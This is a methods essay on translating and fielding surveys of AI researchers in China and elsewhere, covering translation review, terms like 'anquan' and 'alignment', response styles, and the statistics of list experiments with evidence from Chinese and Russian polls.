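Janet Harkness and colleagues developed the standard procedure for survey translation, which the European Social Survey uses. Its steps are translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation. ESPAI's phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" is a good test of this procedure, because Chinese has no everyday noun for "disempowerment".

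1. Two translators work separately into their native language. At least one should be an AI researcher who still works in Chinese, since terms change quickly. One writes that humanity is "deprived of power" (被剥夺权力), and the other that it "loses its say over its own future" (丧失对自身未来的主导权).
2. The translators meet a reviewer who knows questionnaire design and compare the drafts line by line. They notice that "deprived of power" suggests a culprit and reads like a phrase about political rights, which the English does not intend.
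3. An adjudicator chooses the second version. If neither had worked, the adjudicator could have asked for a change to the English, which is easy only if nobody has sent out the English survey yet.
4. The team tries the result on a few respondents, mostly Chinese researchers abroad, before the application to the Chinese regulators goes in.
5. Somebody records both drafts, the choice and the reason, so that a later survey does not reopen the question or quietly change the wording.

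Many teams use back-translation instead. One person translates into Chinese, another translates the result into English, and the team compares the two English texts. This catches omissions but can miss clumsy literal translations, because a bilingual colleague who recognises one will restore the original English term. Language models can now supply a competent draft for the first step, but two drafts from similar models are likely to share the same choice of term, so at least one should come from a person.

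### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". It appears in the terms for food safety and cybersecurity and in the name of the Ministry of State Security. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which signalled a shift of priorities, but a straightforward Chinese translation of the two names is the same.

Official translators decide case by case whether to translate *anquan* as "safety" or "security". The English version of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for AI that is "more secure", while a 2024 document from a national standards committee has the English title *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Both use *anquan* in Chinese. The 2024 framework's list of *anquan* risks includes biased outputs, stolen models and AI escaping human control.

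The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a researcher in Shanghai who says that AI *anquan* worries them may have hackers in mind, while a researcher in Berkeley asked about "AI safety" may be thinking of systems that resist being switched off. Suppose that in both countries 30% of researchers are very worried about losing control of AI and 60% about AI-assisted hacking. If everyone in America reads the question as loss of control, and a random half of those in China read it as hacking, the survey will find 30% very worried in America and 45% in China. The word also sounds official because "coordinating development and *anquan*" is a Communist Party slogan, and agreeing that *anquan* matters is the standard answer.

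Adding an adjective to 安全 does not fully solve this. Chinese engineers do distinguish "functional safety" (功能安全) from "information security" (信息安全), but they use the first term for things like brakes and factory machinery. It works better to drop the noun in every language, including English, and describe events. One question can ask about AI systems that cause serious harm by acting against the intentions of the people running them, and another about people who use AI to break into computer networks.

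Three other terms need the same treatment. The misreadings in the table are guesses for native speakers to test in interviews.

| English term | Chinese rendering | Possible misreading | Event to describe instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 生存性风险, "risk to survival", as in the subtitle of the Chinese edition of Toby Ord's *The Precipice* | The more literal 存在风险 is also everyday Chinese for "there are risks" | All humans die, or humanity permanently loses its say over its own future |
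| Control | 控制, or in policy documents 可控, "controllable" | 可控 also appears in slogans about not depending on foreign technology | People can no longer correct an AI system or switch it off |
| Alignment | 对齐, the term used by Peking University's alignment researchers | Office slang for getting colleagues to agree; "value alignment" may suggest officially approved values | An AI system pursues the goals that its developers intended |

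### Interviews and written probes

Cognitive interviews show how people arrive at their answers. A respondent reads a draft question aloud, says whatever comes to mind while answering, and then answers follow-up questions such as "What did you picture when you read 'control'?" The interviewer should be a native speaker from outside the respondent's institution and take notes instead of recording if the respondent prefers not to be recorded.

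Ten interviews per language find most of the serious problems. If a share *q* of respondents misreads a question, the chance that at least one of *n* interviewees does so is

chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

A misreading that affects 15% of people has an 80% chance of appearing at least once in ten interviews and a 96% chance in twenty. Interviews are much worse for estimating how common the misreading is, and written probes help with that.

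A written probe is an open question that follows a closed one in the main survey, for example "Which kinds of harm did you think of when you answered?" Dorothée Behr and colleagues tried this in web surveys in six countries, after a question about people's right to civil disobedience. The respondents who mainly associated civil disobedience with violence or destruction were in the United States and Canada. A reader who saw only the ratings could have concluded that North Americans valued the right itself less.

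A team surveying AI researchers might show a probe to 150 people in each country and have coders sort the replies without knowing where they came from. If 55% in China and 20% in America mention hacking or data leaks, the standard error of the gap is about 5 points, so the two groups are almost certainly answering different questions. Reading the replies takes time, though. According to Murphy and colleagues, the expert panel's forecasters wrote 1.7 million words of explanation, far more than a small survey team could code by hand.

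### Giving bilingual researchers one language at random

The most direct way to test a translation is to randomly assign bilingual researchers to the Chinese or the English questionnaire. Because the two groups differ only by chance, any difference in their answers that is too large to be due to chance comes from the language. Most Chinese authors at leading AI conferences read English well, which makes them unusually suitable for this test.

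Questions about politics have done fairly well in such tests, with exceptions. In a study published by Meuleman, Davidov and Seddig (2018) in *Comparative Survey Analysis*, Diana Zavala-Rojas had 255 bilingual residents of the Netherlands answer the same questions twice in one sitting, first in Dutch and then, after an unrelated questionnaire, in Arabic, English, German, Papiamento or Turkish. Two independent translators and an adjudicator had prepared each new version, which was tried out on as few as one respondent per language. Average trust in institutions did not differ significantly between languages, and average satisfaction with politics and the economy was 3.61 out of 10 in Dutch and 3.87 in the other language, a gap too small to matter for most purposes.

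Individual answers agreed less well. Across the four attitudes that Zavala-Rojas measured, the correlation between the two languages ranged from 0.64 to 0.79, after the statistical model had removed random error. Language may be why the correlations weren't higher, but nobody answered twice in Dutch, so we can't tell how consistent people's answers would have been in a single language. Everyone also took the two versions in the same order. And because there were only 30 to 104 people per language, the study had to pool them all, so an upward shift among Turkish speakers could have cancelled a downward one among German speakers.

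Efrén Pérez and Margit Tavits (2017) randomly assigned the interview language among people in Estonia who spoke both Estonian and Russian. Those interviewed in Estonian, which has no obligatory future tense, gave more support to policies with long-term benefits, but not to a policy without an obvious time element. Mandarin also lacks an obligatory future tense, while English and Russian have one, so the finding could matter for surveys about AI risk, where nearly every question is about the future. But the theory that grammar changes how people weigh the future is contested, and an interview in Estonian may also bring a different political community to mind than one in Russian.

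That last possibility applies to China as well. Earlier studies, many of them with Chinese–English bilinguals, found that people describe their values and personality differently depending on the language of the questionnaire. The usual explanation is that a language brings to mind the norms of its culture, which changes the social referent. A gap in a split test could therefore come from a faulty translation or from the Chinese questionnaire making people think of a Chinese audience. If the gap appears on a technical forecast as well as on trust in government, the translation is the more likely cause. If it appears only on trust, the audience is more likely.

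The test needs many people. With 75 researchers per language and a 0–10 scale on which answers have a standard deviation of 2.5, the standard error of the gap between languages is 0.41. If all 150 answer in both languages, in random order, and their two answers correlate at 0.7, the standard error falls to 0.16. But some will remember their first answer and repeat it, which hides a real difference.

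Even if a test on bilingual researchers finds no problem, the translation may still not work for researchers who speak only Chinese, because the test leaves them out. Bilingual researchers who read English papers every day will mentally translate *anquan* in a question about AI back to "safety" and answer accordingly. Someone who works only in Chinese may not.

### Habits in using answer scales

Response styles can produce a gap between countries even when everyone understands the question. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and others favor the middle or the ends of a scale. In a 1995 comparison of students by Chuansheng Chen and colleagues, those in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than those in Canada and the United States, and the Americans chose the extremes most. The differences were too small to change how the countries compared on average. Anne-Wil Harzing,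 who surveyed students in 26 countries, found more middle answers and fewer extreme ones on questionnaires in English than on those in the students' own language. An English-only survey could therefore make researchers outside the English-speaking world look more moderate than they are.

The habit of agreeing is easy to measure. A random half of respondents see the statement "Governments should slow AI development", and the rest see "Governments should not slow AI development". Let *c* be the share who agree with either statement regardless of their view, and *T* the true share in favour of slowing. Agreement with the first statement is then *c* + (1 − *c*) × *T*, and agreement with the second is *c* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *T*). Added together they come to 1 + *c*, so

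*c* = agreement with the statement + agreement with its opposite − 1

If 52% agree with the first statement and 68% with its opposite, *c* is 20% and *T* is 40%. In a country with the same *T* but a *c* of only 5%, 43% would agree with the first statement. A survey that used only that statement would show a 9-point gap between countries whose researchers hold the same views. The formula assumes that everyone has a view and that habitual agreers are as likely as others to favour slowing.

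It is better to avoid agree/disagree questions, because some people tend to agree with any statement. "Should AI development be slower, faster or about the same speed as now?" avoids this problem, and ESPAI's question on the pace of progress took roughly this form. Asking people to pick the two most worrying of six scenarios removes the scale entirely, but doesn't show how worried they are overall. If a scale is unavoidable, every point should have a label, and the translators should treat the labels as carefully as the question, since the distance between "a great deal" and "quite a lot" may differ between languages. The team should also run the scale from high to low for a random half of respondents. Meuleman and colleagues also published an experiment with German and Israeli students in which the direction of the scale changed the answers, by similar amounts whether people read from left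 to right or from right to left.

Even with these formats, two researchers with the same opinion can still disagree about what counts as "very worried". To detect that, a team needs to have every respondent rate the same set of cases, or run statistical tests on several questions at once.

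## List experiments: how they work and how many respondents they need

Respondents who understand a well-translated question may still answer falsely out of caution. A list experiment removes the reason for caution by asking only how many of several statements are true of them, not which ones. Judith Droitcour Miller introduced the method in a 1984 dissertation, and political scientists now use it far more than any other technique for sensitive questions.

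### A list for AI researchers

Suppose a team wants to know how many researchers in a country worry about their own government's use of AI for surveillance. It has 300 respondents and splits them at random into two groups of 150. The first group reads this:

How many of these statements are true of you? Please give only the number.

- I would rather attend a small workshop than a large conference.
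- I think leading AI conferences accept too many papers.
- I worry that students rely too much on AI tools.
- I have changed my main research topic in the past three years.

The second group sees the same four control statements and one more, "I worry about my government's use of AI to monitor people". The survey software shuffles the order for everyone. The statement about students gives cover, since a list with only one worry on it would make that worry stand out. The answers might look like this:

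| Number reported | Four statements | Five statements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 | 30 | 21 |
| 2 | 72 | 54 |
| 3 | 36 | 50 |
| 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 5 | – | 3 |
| Respondents | 150 | 150 |

The first group's answers add up to 310, an average of 2.07, and the second group's add up to 370, an average of 2.47. Apart from chance, only the fifth statement can explain the difference of 0.40, so the team estimates that about 40% of researchers in the country worry about government surveillance. The team can't tell whether a particular person who answered "three" is one of them.

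The estimate is very imprecise. The variance of the answers (the average squared distance from the mean) is 0.76 in the first group and 1.03 in the second. The standard error is therefore √(0.76/150 + 1.03/150) = 0.109, or 10.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 61%.

### What has to be true for the estimate to work

Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, set out the method's two assumptions. The first, called no design effects, is that adding the sensitive statement does not change how many of the control statements people count. People may lie about the control statements, as long as they do so equally on both lists. The second is that nobody lies about the sensitive statement.

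A design effect could easily occur here. After reading about state surveillance, a respondent may decide that students' use of AI tools is hardly a worry and not count it. Others may report an implausibly low number to distance themselves from the fifth statement. Blair and Imai advise choosing clear control statements on which people already hold firm views.

People at either end of the scale find it hardest to answer honestly. Someone for whom all five statements are true would reveal the sensitive one by answering "five", and may say "four" instead, which is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect occurs when only the sensitive statement is true of someone, who then says "zero" because "one" feels too revealing. Both effects push the estimate down. Blair and Imai show how to calculate the largest possible underestimate, and in this example the true figure could be as high as 45%. The team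 can keep the problem small by mixing common and rare control statements, so that few people agree with all or none of them.

The statement should also be worded so that agreeing is the risky answer. If Chinese researchers overstate their trust in the government, a list containing "I trust my government to regulate AI" would reveal the distrust of anyone who answered "zero". The wording "I doubt that my government can regulate AI well" avoids that.

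The protection is only partial even in the middle of the scale. The table below uses the counts above to estimate the share of all respondents with each combination of answers.

| Control statements that are true | Worried about surveillance | Not worried |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 7.3% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 19.3% | 28.7% |
| 3 | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 2.0% | 2.7% |

The 19.3%, for example, is the difference between the share of people who answered two or fewer on the short list (107 of 150, or 71.3%) and the share who did on the long list (78 of 150, or 52.0%). These 19.3% must agree with two control statements and be worried about surveillance, because the extra statement raised their answer from two to three. Anyone who answers "four" on the long list either agrees with three control statements and is worried (10.0%) or agrees with all four and is not (2.7%). The chance that such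 a person is worried is therefore 79%, about twice the average, and AI researchers are well able to work this out.

List experiments also can't detect beliefs that respondents won't admit to themselves. A company researcher who doesn't want to admit, even privately, that the work is dangerous will also leave that statement out of the count.

### A test for design effects

Blair and Imai use the same calculation to test the first assumption. An extra statement can raise a person's count by one or leave it unchanged. If one of the ten shares is negative by more than chance would explain, some people must have changed their answers to the control statements.

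They applied the test to a well-known 1991 American survey that asked how many things on a list made people angry. The sensitive item was a black family moving in next door. The estimated share of white respondents who were angry about that and nothing else was −1.7%, with a standard error of 0.8 points, and the list failed the test. A second list, with the same control items and a sensitive item about affirmative action, passed.

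All ten shares in the surveillance example are positive, so that list passes the test, but this is weak reassurance. If a fifth of the people who saw the long list had left out one statement that was true of them, the estimate would fall from 40% to about 20%, but only one of the ten shares would turn negative. That share would be −1.5%, with a standard error of 2.3 points, so the test would almost certainly miss the error. Blair and Imai's simulations show that the test has little power when about half of people hold the sensitive view and the control counts are in the middle of their range. In some cases a larger sample doesn't help.

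Blair and colleagues found that 160 of the 166 list experiments they could check passed. They warn that researchers may not have published lists that failed.

### Careless answers

Counting true statements takes more effort than answering yes or no, and some people will guess. Let *m* be the share of respondents who answer carelessly and *d* the difference between the average answers that such people give to the long and short lists. If careless people are as likely as others to hold the view, then on average

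list estimate = (1 − *m*) × *T* + *m* × *d*

where *T* is the true prevalence. People who pick a number at random will average 2 on the list of four statements and 2.5 on the list of five, so *d* is 0.5 and the estimate moves towards 50%. If a fifth of respondents do this, a true prevalence of 40% becomes 42%, which hardly matters, but a true prevalence of 5% becomes 14%. As Blair, Chou and Imai (2019), in *List Experiments with Measurement Error*, point out, inattention is most misleading when the sensitive trait is rare. It can also create a gap between countries. If the true figure is 5% in both and a twentieth of respondents guess in one country but a fifth in the other, the estimates will be 7% and 14%.

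*The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice* (Kuhn and Vivyan, 2021) provides the best evidence on how much this matters. Kuhn and Vivyan ran list experiments on non-voting after the 2017 general elections in New Zealand and Britain, with the British sample drawn from London, and had official records of whether each respondent had voted. Both lists gave a higher figure for non-voting than a direct question did, which researchers would normally take as a sign of more honest answers. But the records showed that neither list got more of the real non-voters to admit it, and that both wrongly counted some voters as non-voters. The direct question had less error overall, even though the lists had passed the standard checks.

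Both samples were relatively well educated, so a team can't assume that AI researchers would do much better. But admitting to not voting is only mildly embarrassing. Kuhn and Vivyan expect lists to beat direct questions when the topic is more sensitive or the hidden view is more common, and criticism of the Chinese government could well be a more sensitive topic.

A team can reduce the error from random answers by adding a statement that is true of almost nobody to the short list, such as "I attended the first NeurIPS conference, in 1987", so that both lists are the same length. People who pick at random then give the same average answer on both lists, so *d* is zero. In the example where a fifth of respondents guess, a true rate of 5% is estimated as 4% instead of 14%, though a true rate of 40% is now estimated as 32%.

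### How many respondents a list needs

Blair and colleagues give a formula for the variance of a list estimate, whose square root is the standard error. With *N* respondents split evenly between the lists,

variance = [ *T* × (1 − *T*) + 4*V* + 4*C* ] / (*N* − 1)

*V* is the variance of the control count, meaning how much people differ in the number of control statements that are true of them. *C* is the covariance between that count and the sensitive view, which is positive if people who hold the view tend to agree with more of the control statements. *V* is multiplied by 4 because each average uses only half the respondents, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one average from the other doubles the variance again.

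The variance of a direct question has only the first of these three terms, with the share who say yes in place of *T*.

Across past studies, *V* averaged 0.75 and *C* averaged 0.025. With those values, a true prevalence of 50% and 2,000 respondents, the standard error is 4.1 points for a list experiment and 1.1 points for a direct question with 10 points of bias. The list estimate therefore has about 14 times the variance, (4.1/1.1)², so a list experiment would need about 28,000 respondents to match the precision of 2,000 direct answers.

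Now take 300 researchers per country, about the number of respondents in China in the UCL survey.

1. The top of the list formula is 0.25 + 4 × 0.75 + 4 × 0.025 = 3.35. The control statements account for 3.0 of that.
2. The list's standard error is √(3.35/299) = 0.106, or 10.6 points. For an unbiased direct question it is √(0.25/299) = 0.029, or 2.9 points.
3. The standard error of a gap between two countries of this size is √2 times as large, which is 15.0 points for the list and 4.1 for the direct question.
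4. The usual planning target is 80% power, which means that four surveys in five would find a statistically significant gap if a gap of that size existed. This requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors, because a result has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant and another 0.84 gives four samples in five enough room to clear that bar. The smallest detectable gap is therefore about 42 points for the list and 11 for the direct question.

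The formula gives 10.6 points, compared with 10.9 in the worked example, mainly because the formula omits some of the random variation from sampling.

A gap of 42 points is larger than the 30-point gap between researchers and the British public in the UCL survey, which this list experiment would probably miss. Adding respondents in only one country helps a little. With the 940 or so Americans in the UCL data and 300 people in China, the smallest detectable gap is still about 34 points. To detect a 10-point gap, the team would need about 5,300 respondents in each country. At ESPAI's response rate of 15%, that means inviting about 35,000 researchers per country, nearly twice as many as ESPAI invited worldwide.

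A real survey shows the same noise. After Kenya's 2007 election, Eric Kramon ran list experiments on whether people had received money from a party or politician, and whether it had decided their vote. The counts reprinted by Blair and colleagues give estimates of 20% for the first and 23% for the second. Money cannot have decided the votes of more people than received it, but with roughly 600 people per list, each estimate has a standard error of about 5 points.

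Imprecision is a price worth paying if the direct question is biased enough. The standard way to compare the two is by their typical total error, which combines bias and chance:

total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

With 300 respondents, a list experiment's total error is 10.6 points if its assumptions hold. A direct question has the same total error when its bias is √(10.6² − 2.9²), or about 10 points. If its bias is smaller, the direct question is usually closer to the truth. This threshold falls to 5.5 points with 1,000 respondents and 4 with 2,000.

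With 300 respondents in each of two countries, a direct question estimates the gap between them more accurately than a list experiment unless the bias in direct answers differs between the countries by more than about 14 percentage points.

List experiments are especially unsuited to measuring rare views. The standard error barely depends on prevalence, so at 5% prevalence it is still about 10 points, and the estimate could easily be negative. Adding a second sensitive statement also reduces precision. If 300 people are divided among a control list and two lists with different sensitive statements, each estimate uses only 200 of them and has a standard error of 13 points.

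### Three ways to get more precision

Miller also proposed the double list experiment. Everyone answers two lists, A and B, with different control statements. A random half see the sensitive statement in list A, and the rest see it in list B. The team then averages the two estimates. Because everyone reads the sensitive statement once, the variance falls by about half. With 300 respondents per country, the standard error drops to 7.5 points and the detectable gap to about 30.

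The variance falls further if people who report high numbers on list A also report high numbers on list B. Each of them then raises the average of one long list and one short list, and the two effects cancel. The team can also check the estimates from A and B against each other, though with 300 people they could differ by 30 points by chance.

The easiest improvement is to choose control statements that give most people a similar count, because this needs no extra respondents or questions. Miller advised pairing statements that few people would both accept, such as "I would rather work in a university than in a company" and "I would rather work in a company than in a university". Nearly everyone agrees with exactly one of them, so the pair adds almost no noise. If this lowers *V* from 0.75 to 0.40, the formula's numerator falls from 3.35 to 1.95, or by 42%. Blair and colleagues put the gain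 from such advice at 40–55%, which lowers the detectable gap to 28–32 points. However, making the counts too similar removes the protection. If everyone knew that the control count was always two, an answer of "three" would reveal that the respondent agreed with the sensitive statement.

The third improvement uses direct answers as well. Aronow, Coppock and colleagues (2013), in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence*, assume that some people hide a sensitive view but nobody falsely claims one. Anyone who admits the view can then be counted at once, and the list is needed only for the rest:

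prevalence = share who say yes + share who say no × list estimate among those who say no

Suppose 60 of 300 researchers (20%) say, when asked directly, that they worry about government surveillance, and the list estimate among the other 240 is 25%. The combined estimate is 20% + 80% × 25% = 40%. Its standard error is about 9.6 percentage points, compared with 10.8 for the list alone, calculated the same way. This reduces the variance by about 20%. In past applications, the reduction was 12–50%.

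The gain depends on how many people admit the view. If only 5% did, the variance would fall by about 5%, so the method helps least in the countries where the most people hide the view. It also overestimates prevalence if some people falsely claim the view, as junior staff might when their company's leaders talk about extinction. Asking directly creates the record that the list was meant to avoid, so a team shouldn't ask directly when the question could endanger respondents.

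The direct question allows two more checks. First, among people who openly admit the view, the average count should be exactly one higher for the long list than for the short list. With 60 such people, this check would reliably detect only a shortfall of about 0.6 or more. The second check is whether people who saw the long list answer the direct question differently from those who saw the short one, which would suggest that the list influenced them. Blair and Imai recommend asking the direct question after the list, so that it cannot affect the counts.

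| Design, 300 respondents per country | Standard error in one country | Detectable gap between two countries |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 2.9 points | 11 points |
| Standard list | 10.6 | 42 |
| Double list | 7.5 | 30 |
| Better control statements | 7.1–8.2 | 28–32 |
| List combined with direct question | 7.5–9.9 | 30–39 |

If the gains from all three improvements multiplied, the detectable gap would be 14–22 points. That is optimistic, because the average *V* of 0.75 already includes some well-designed lists. A study of an American ballot measure achieved a larger gain, an 88% cut in variance, by using the official vote totals, but no official totals exist for the opinions of AI researchers.

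### When a list is worth running

Among experts, a list experiment makes most sense for a view that is common and widely hidden. If 40% of researchers hold a view, a quarter of them have to conceal it before the direct question's bias reaches the 10-point threshold for a standard list with 300 respondents. A double list lowers the threshold to 7 points, so only about one in six of them have to conceal it. If only 10% hold a view, concealment can hardly push the bias past the threshold, so the direct question is nearly always better.

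Suppose that 40% of respondents in each of two countries hold a view, and that everyone in country A is candid. A standard list would estimate the difference between the countries better than a direct question only if more than a third of the people who hold the view in country B hid it when asked directly. With a double list, the threshold is about a quarter. Concealment on that scale is plausible for questions about surveillance or distrust of the government in China. It is much less plausible for questions about the probability of extinction, where the pressures on respondents are weaker and point in different directions.

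A large sample can also justify a list experiment. If all 2,778 ESPAI respondents had been given one, the standard error would have been about 3.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to estimate what share of AI researchers worldwide hold a view, but most countries would have had too few respondents to compare.

If a leaked answer could harm someone, Blair and colleagues think safety alone may well justify a list experiment's loss of precision. Lists can also reduce skipped questions. In a 1994 American survey, 6.5% of respondents did not answer a direct question about affirmative action, while everyone answered the list version.

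A team that decides to run a list experiment should use it in every country, including those where it expects candid answers. If it asked Chinese researchers through a list and Americans directly, careless counting alone could produce a gap between the two groups. The team should also test only one or two sensitive statements, chosen from the pilot before anyone sees the main results, and use a double list for each.

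## What list experiments found in China and Russia

With 300 respondents per country, a list experiment beats a direct question only if the direct answers are off by more than about 10 percentage points. Political scientists have asked people in China and Russia about their rulers both directly and through lists, so these countries are the best places to find out whether biases get that large. The list estimates of support are nearly always lower, sometimes by more than 20 points. Some researchers attribute the difference to fear, while others think many people undercount the items that apply to them when a list gets longer.

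### Support for the government in China

Wenfang Tang added a list to the Chinese part of the 2012–13 World Values Survey, which used in-person interviews with a nationally representative sample. His list estimate of trust in the central government was only 4 points below the estimate from direct questioning. Later studies used online samples and found much larger gaps. Xiaojun Li, Weiyi Shi and Boliang Zhu found a 28-point gap for trust in national leaders. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four lists on standard questions about regime support and found gaps of 16 to 22 points. In the version published in 2019, the gap for confidence in the central government was 25 points.

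In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 people online between April and June 2018, just after China removed its presidential term limit. Respondents given the short list reported how many of four groups they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. The long lists added either the central or the local government. Another pair of lists measured support for removing the term limit.

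The largest study is Carter, Carter and Schick's *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024; the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). A market research firm recruited about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and about 2,000 others that November, with quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. The table shows the study's June figures for direct answers. The list estimates for Li's team and for Robinson and Tannenberg come from Hickel's *Support for government in China*, a commentary arguing that the support is genuine. The direct figures for both are those estimates plus the reported gaps.

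| Study | View | Direct | List | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang | Trusts the central government | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Li, Shi and Zhu | Trusts national leaders | 90% | 62% | 28 |
| Robinson and Tannenberg | Has confidence in the central government | 91% | 66% | 25 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Trusts the central government | 90% | 77% | 14 |
| Nicholson and Huang | Trusts the local government | 72% | 67% | 5 |
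| Nicholson and Huang | Supports removing the term limit | 60% | 37% | 23 |
| Carter and colleagues | Supports Xi Jinping's leadership | 94% | 65–70% | 24–29 |
| Carter and colleagues | Thinks the government works for the people | 91% | about 65% | about 26 |
| Carter and colleagues | Thinks China's system of government is best | 86% | just over 50% | about 35 |

Nicholson and Huang's estimates are very imprecise. After weighting, the 95% interval for the list estimate of trust in the central government runs from 56% to 97%, which includes the estimate from direct questioning. The gap between the direct and list estimates is more than two standard errors from zero only for the term limit question. They conclude that people fear the central government more than the local one, but this rests on a difference of about 8 points between two gaps that each have a standard error of about 10 points.

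Carter and colleagues also estimate from the lists that fear of repression keeps nearly 40% of citizens from protesting, compared with 8% when they asked directly. The 8% is a share of the 64% who had said they would not protest, so it is about 5% of all respondents. Some of the gap must arise because people asked directly had to choose between fear and support for the government's policies as their reason, while someone with both reasons could count the list statement about fear.

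Carter and colleagues think Tang's gap was small because his list gave people too little cover. Some of his control statements were easy to check, such as attending a sports match every week, and too many respondents gave the highest or lowest possible count. Interviewers in China have also seen people count list items on their fingers. People may also answer more carelessly online. If a fifth of respondents guess, a true figure of 90% comes out at 82%, and the 8-point difference would look like the effect of fear.

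### Putin's approval and the placebo lists

*Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) first reports little sign that fear inflated Putin's support in Russian polls. The Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, interviewed about 1,600 people in each survey for the study. In January 2015, half the respondents saw the names of three politicians, half saw the same names plus Vladimir Putin, and everyone said how many they supported. The difference between the two averages, 1.11 and 1.92, put Putin's support at 81% (95% interval 70–91%), compared with 86% when people were asked directly.

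Frye's team also ran a placebo list that added Fidel Castro, the former Cuban leader, whom Russians had no reason to be afraid of supporting or rejecting. The list estimate of his support was 9 points below the 60% who said they supported him when asked directly, as large as the gap for Putin.

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, repeated the surveys between November 2020 and June 2022. Putin's gap and the placebo gaps had both grown. Putin's was between 9 and 23 points in the first four surveys, which on its own would suggest that up to 23% of Russians were pretending to support him. The table includes two further placebos, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and the Communist presidential candidate Pavel Grudinin. It also includes the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, whom the authorities had arrested in January 2021. Where the team used two lists,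 the table shows both estimates.

| Person | Survey | Direct | List |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | March 2021 | 63% | 40%, 44% |
| Castro (placebo) | March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Navalny | March 2021 | 22% | 23% |
| Putin | June 2021 | 69% | 46%, 48% |
| Brezhnev (placebo) | June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Grudinin (placebo) | June 2021 | 30% | 18% |
| Putin | June 2022 | 84% | 63%, 55% |
| Castro (placebo) | June 2022 | 54% | 40%, 23% |

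Frye and colleagues call this artificial deflation, respondents' tendency to leave more items out of the count as the list gets longer. Random guessing would not explain it, because guesses pull an estimate towards 50%, and Grudinin's fell from 30% to 18%.

The undercount was also similar in size across the three placebo experiments of 2021, with list estimates at 60–64% of the direct figure. Applying that rate to Putin's direct figure of 63% in March 2021 gives 38–40%, and the two lists gave 40% and 44%. Undercounting alone could therefore explain the entire gap between his direct and list figures.

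In March 2021, the gap on the first list was 23 points for Putin and 22 for Castro, a placebo. The one-point difference has a standard error of about 7, so the data rule out a 20-point bias from fear but not a 10-point one, and some respondents may still have lied about Putin.

Fear could explain the whole Russian gap only if Russians were also hiding their true opinions of Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin, but not of Navalny. Frye and colleagues find undercounting more plausible, so Putin was most likely about as popular as the polls suggested. If people undercounted Navalny at the same rate, his true support in March 2021 was about 37%, compared with the 22% who admitted supporting him. Frye and colleagues also allow that the undercount may vary between politicians, in which case these lists can't measure anyone's popularity.

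Nobody knows why the undercount grew. Since 2015, Levada had switched from paper to tablets and taken over the random assignment, but Frye and colleagues found no sign that either change caused the problem. In June 2022 they also replaced the politicians used as control items with statements about ordinary life, such as reading more than one newspaper a week. Those lists did worse, with gaps of 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro. A survey of AI researchers would use lists like these, without politicians as control items.

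Longer lists can also push estimates up. Noah Buckley and colleagues found inflated support for Putin in online Russian samples. Riambau and Ostwald (2019), in *Placebo Statements in List Experiments*, found that adding an item raised counts among less educated respondents. They recommend padding the short list with an impossible statement, but *Dealing with measurement error in list experiments* shows mathematically that this does not, in general, remove the bias from careless answers. Padding also cannot replace a placebo list, because it does not measure how much miscounting remains.

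### How much of the Chinese gap is fear?

Carter and colleagues describe no placebo list in their article, so their gap could be any mixture of fear and miscounting. If their respondents had undercounted at the 2021 Russian rate, the list experiment would have shown 56–60% support for Xi even if 94% truly supported him, which is lower than the 65–70% they found. The Russian rate may not apply, since the Russian interviews were in person and the Chinese survey was online, but without a placebo list the Chinese rate is unknown.

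Their protest question is better evidence of fear, because the list figure was higher than the direct one and undercounting would have lowered the list figure. Guessing could have raised it, but about four-fifths of respondents would have had to guess to increase it from 5% to 40%. Even after allowing for the different question forms, some people probably hid their fear.

Two of Carter and colleagues' stronger claims are less well supported. They call their list estimates an upper bound on the Party's support, which is true only if respondents don't undercount. They also say that Chinese respondents conceal nearly three times as much as Russians, but this compares Chinese data from 2020 with Russian data from 2015. By March 2021 the Russian gaps were 19 and 23 points, not far below the Chinese average. Carter and colleagues give that average as 28.5 points in one place and 25.5 in another.

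*In Government We Trust* (Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, 2022) looked for fear without using lists. It measured implicit trust, meaning automatic feelings that people cannot easily fake. Such tests usually time how quickly people sort words like "government" together with good or bad words. According to Hickel, the study found about as much implicit trust as people reported when asked directly, and concluded that the trust was largely genuine. Carter and colleagues object that a test on a computer offers little anonymity, and that a frightened person may have learned to link the government with good words.

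Hickel also describes an experiment by Xuchuan Lei and Jie Lu, who told a random group of Chinese respondents that the Party was sponsoring the survey. This group did not report more trust or skip more questions than the others. This is evidence that respondents did not strongly fear the sponsor, but the result would be the same if they assumed that the Party could see any survey.

### The pooled estimates

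Blair and colleagues pooled list experiments from many countries. In 21 studies where researchers expected people to exaggerate their support for an authoritarian regime, direct questions gave estimates that were on average 14 points higher than those from list experiments (95% interval 7 to 21). In 13 studies where researchers expected people to hide criticism, direct questions gave estimates that were on average 8 points lower (95% interval 0 to 16).

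The bias varies widely around these averages. Blair and colleagues calculated that the bias in a new study would probably fall between 14 points of under-reporting and 42 points of over-reporting for support, and between 31 points of under-reporting and 16 points of over-reporting for criticism. Their pool of 34 studies ends in 2017, so it leaves out the Chinese studies from 2018 onward. Four of the 34 are Frye's Russian lists from 2015.

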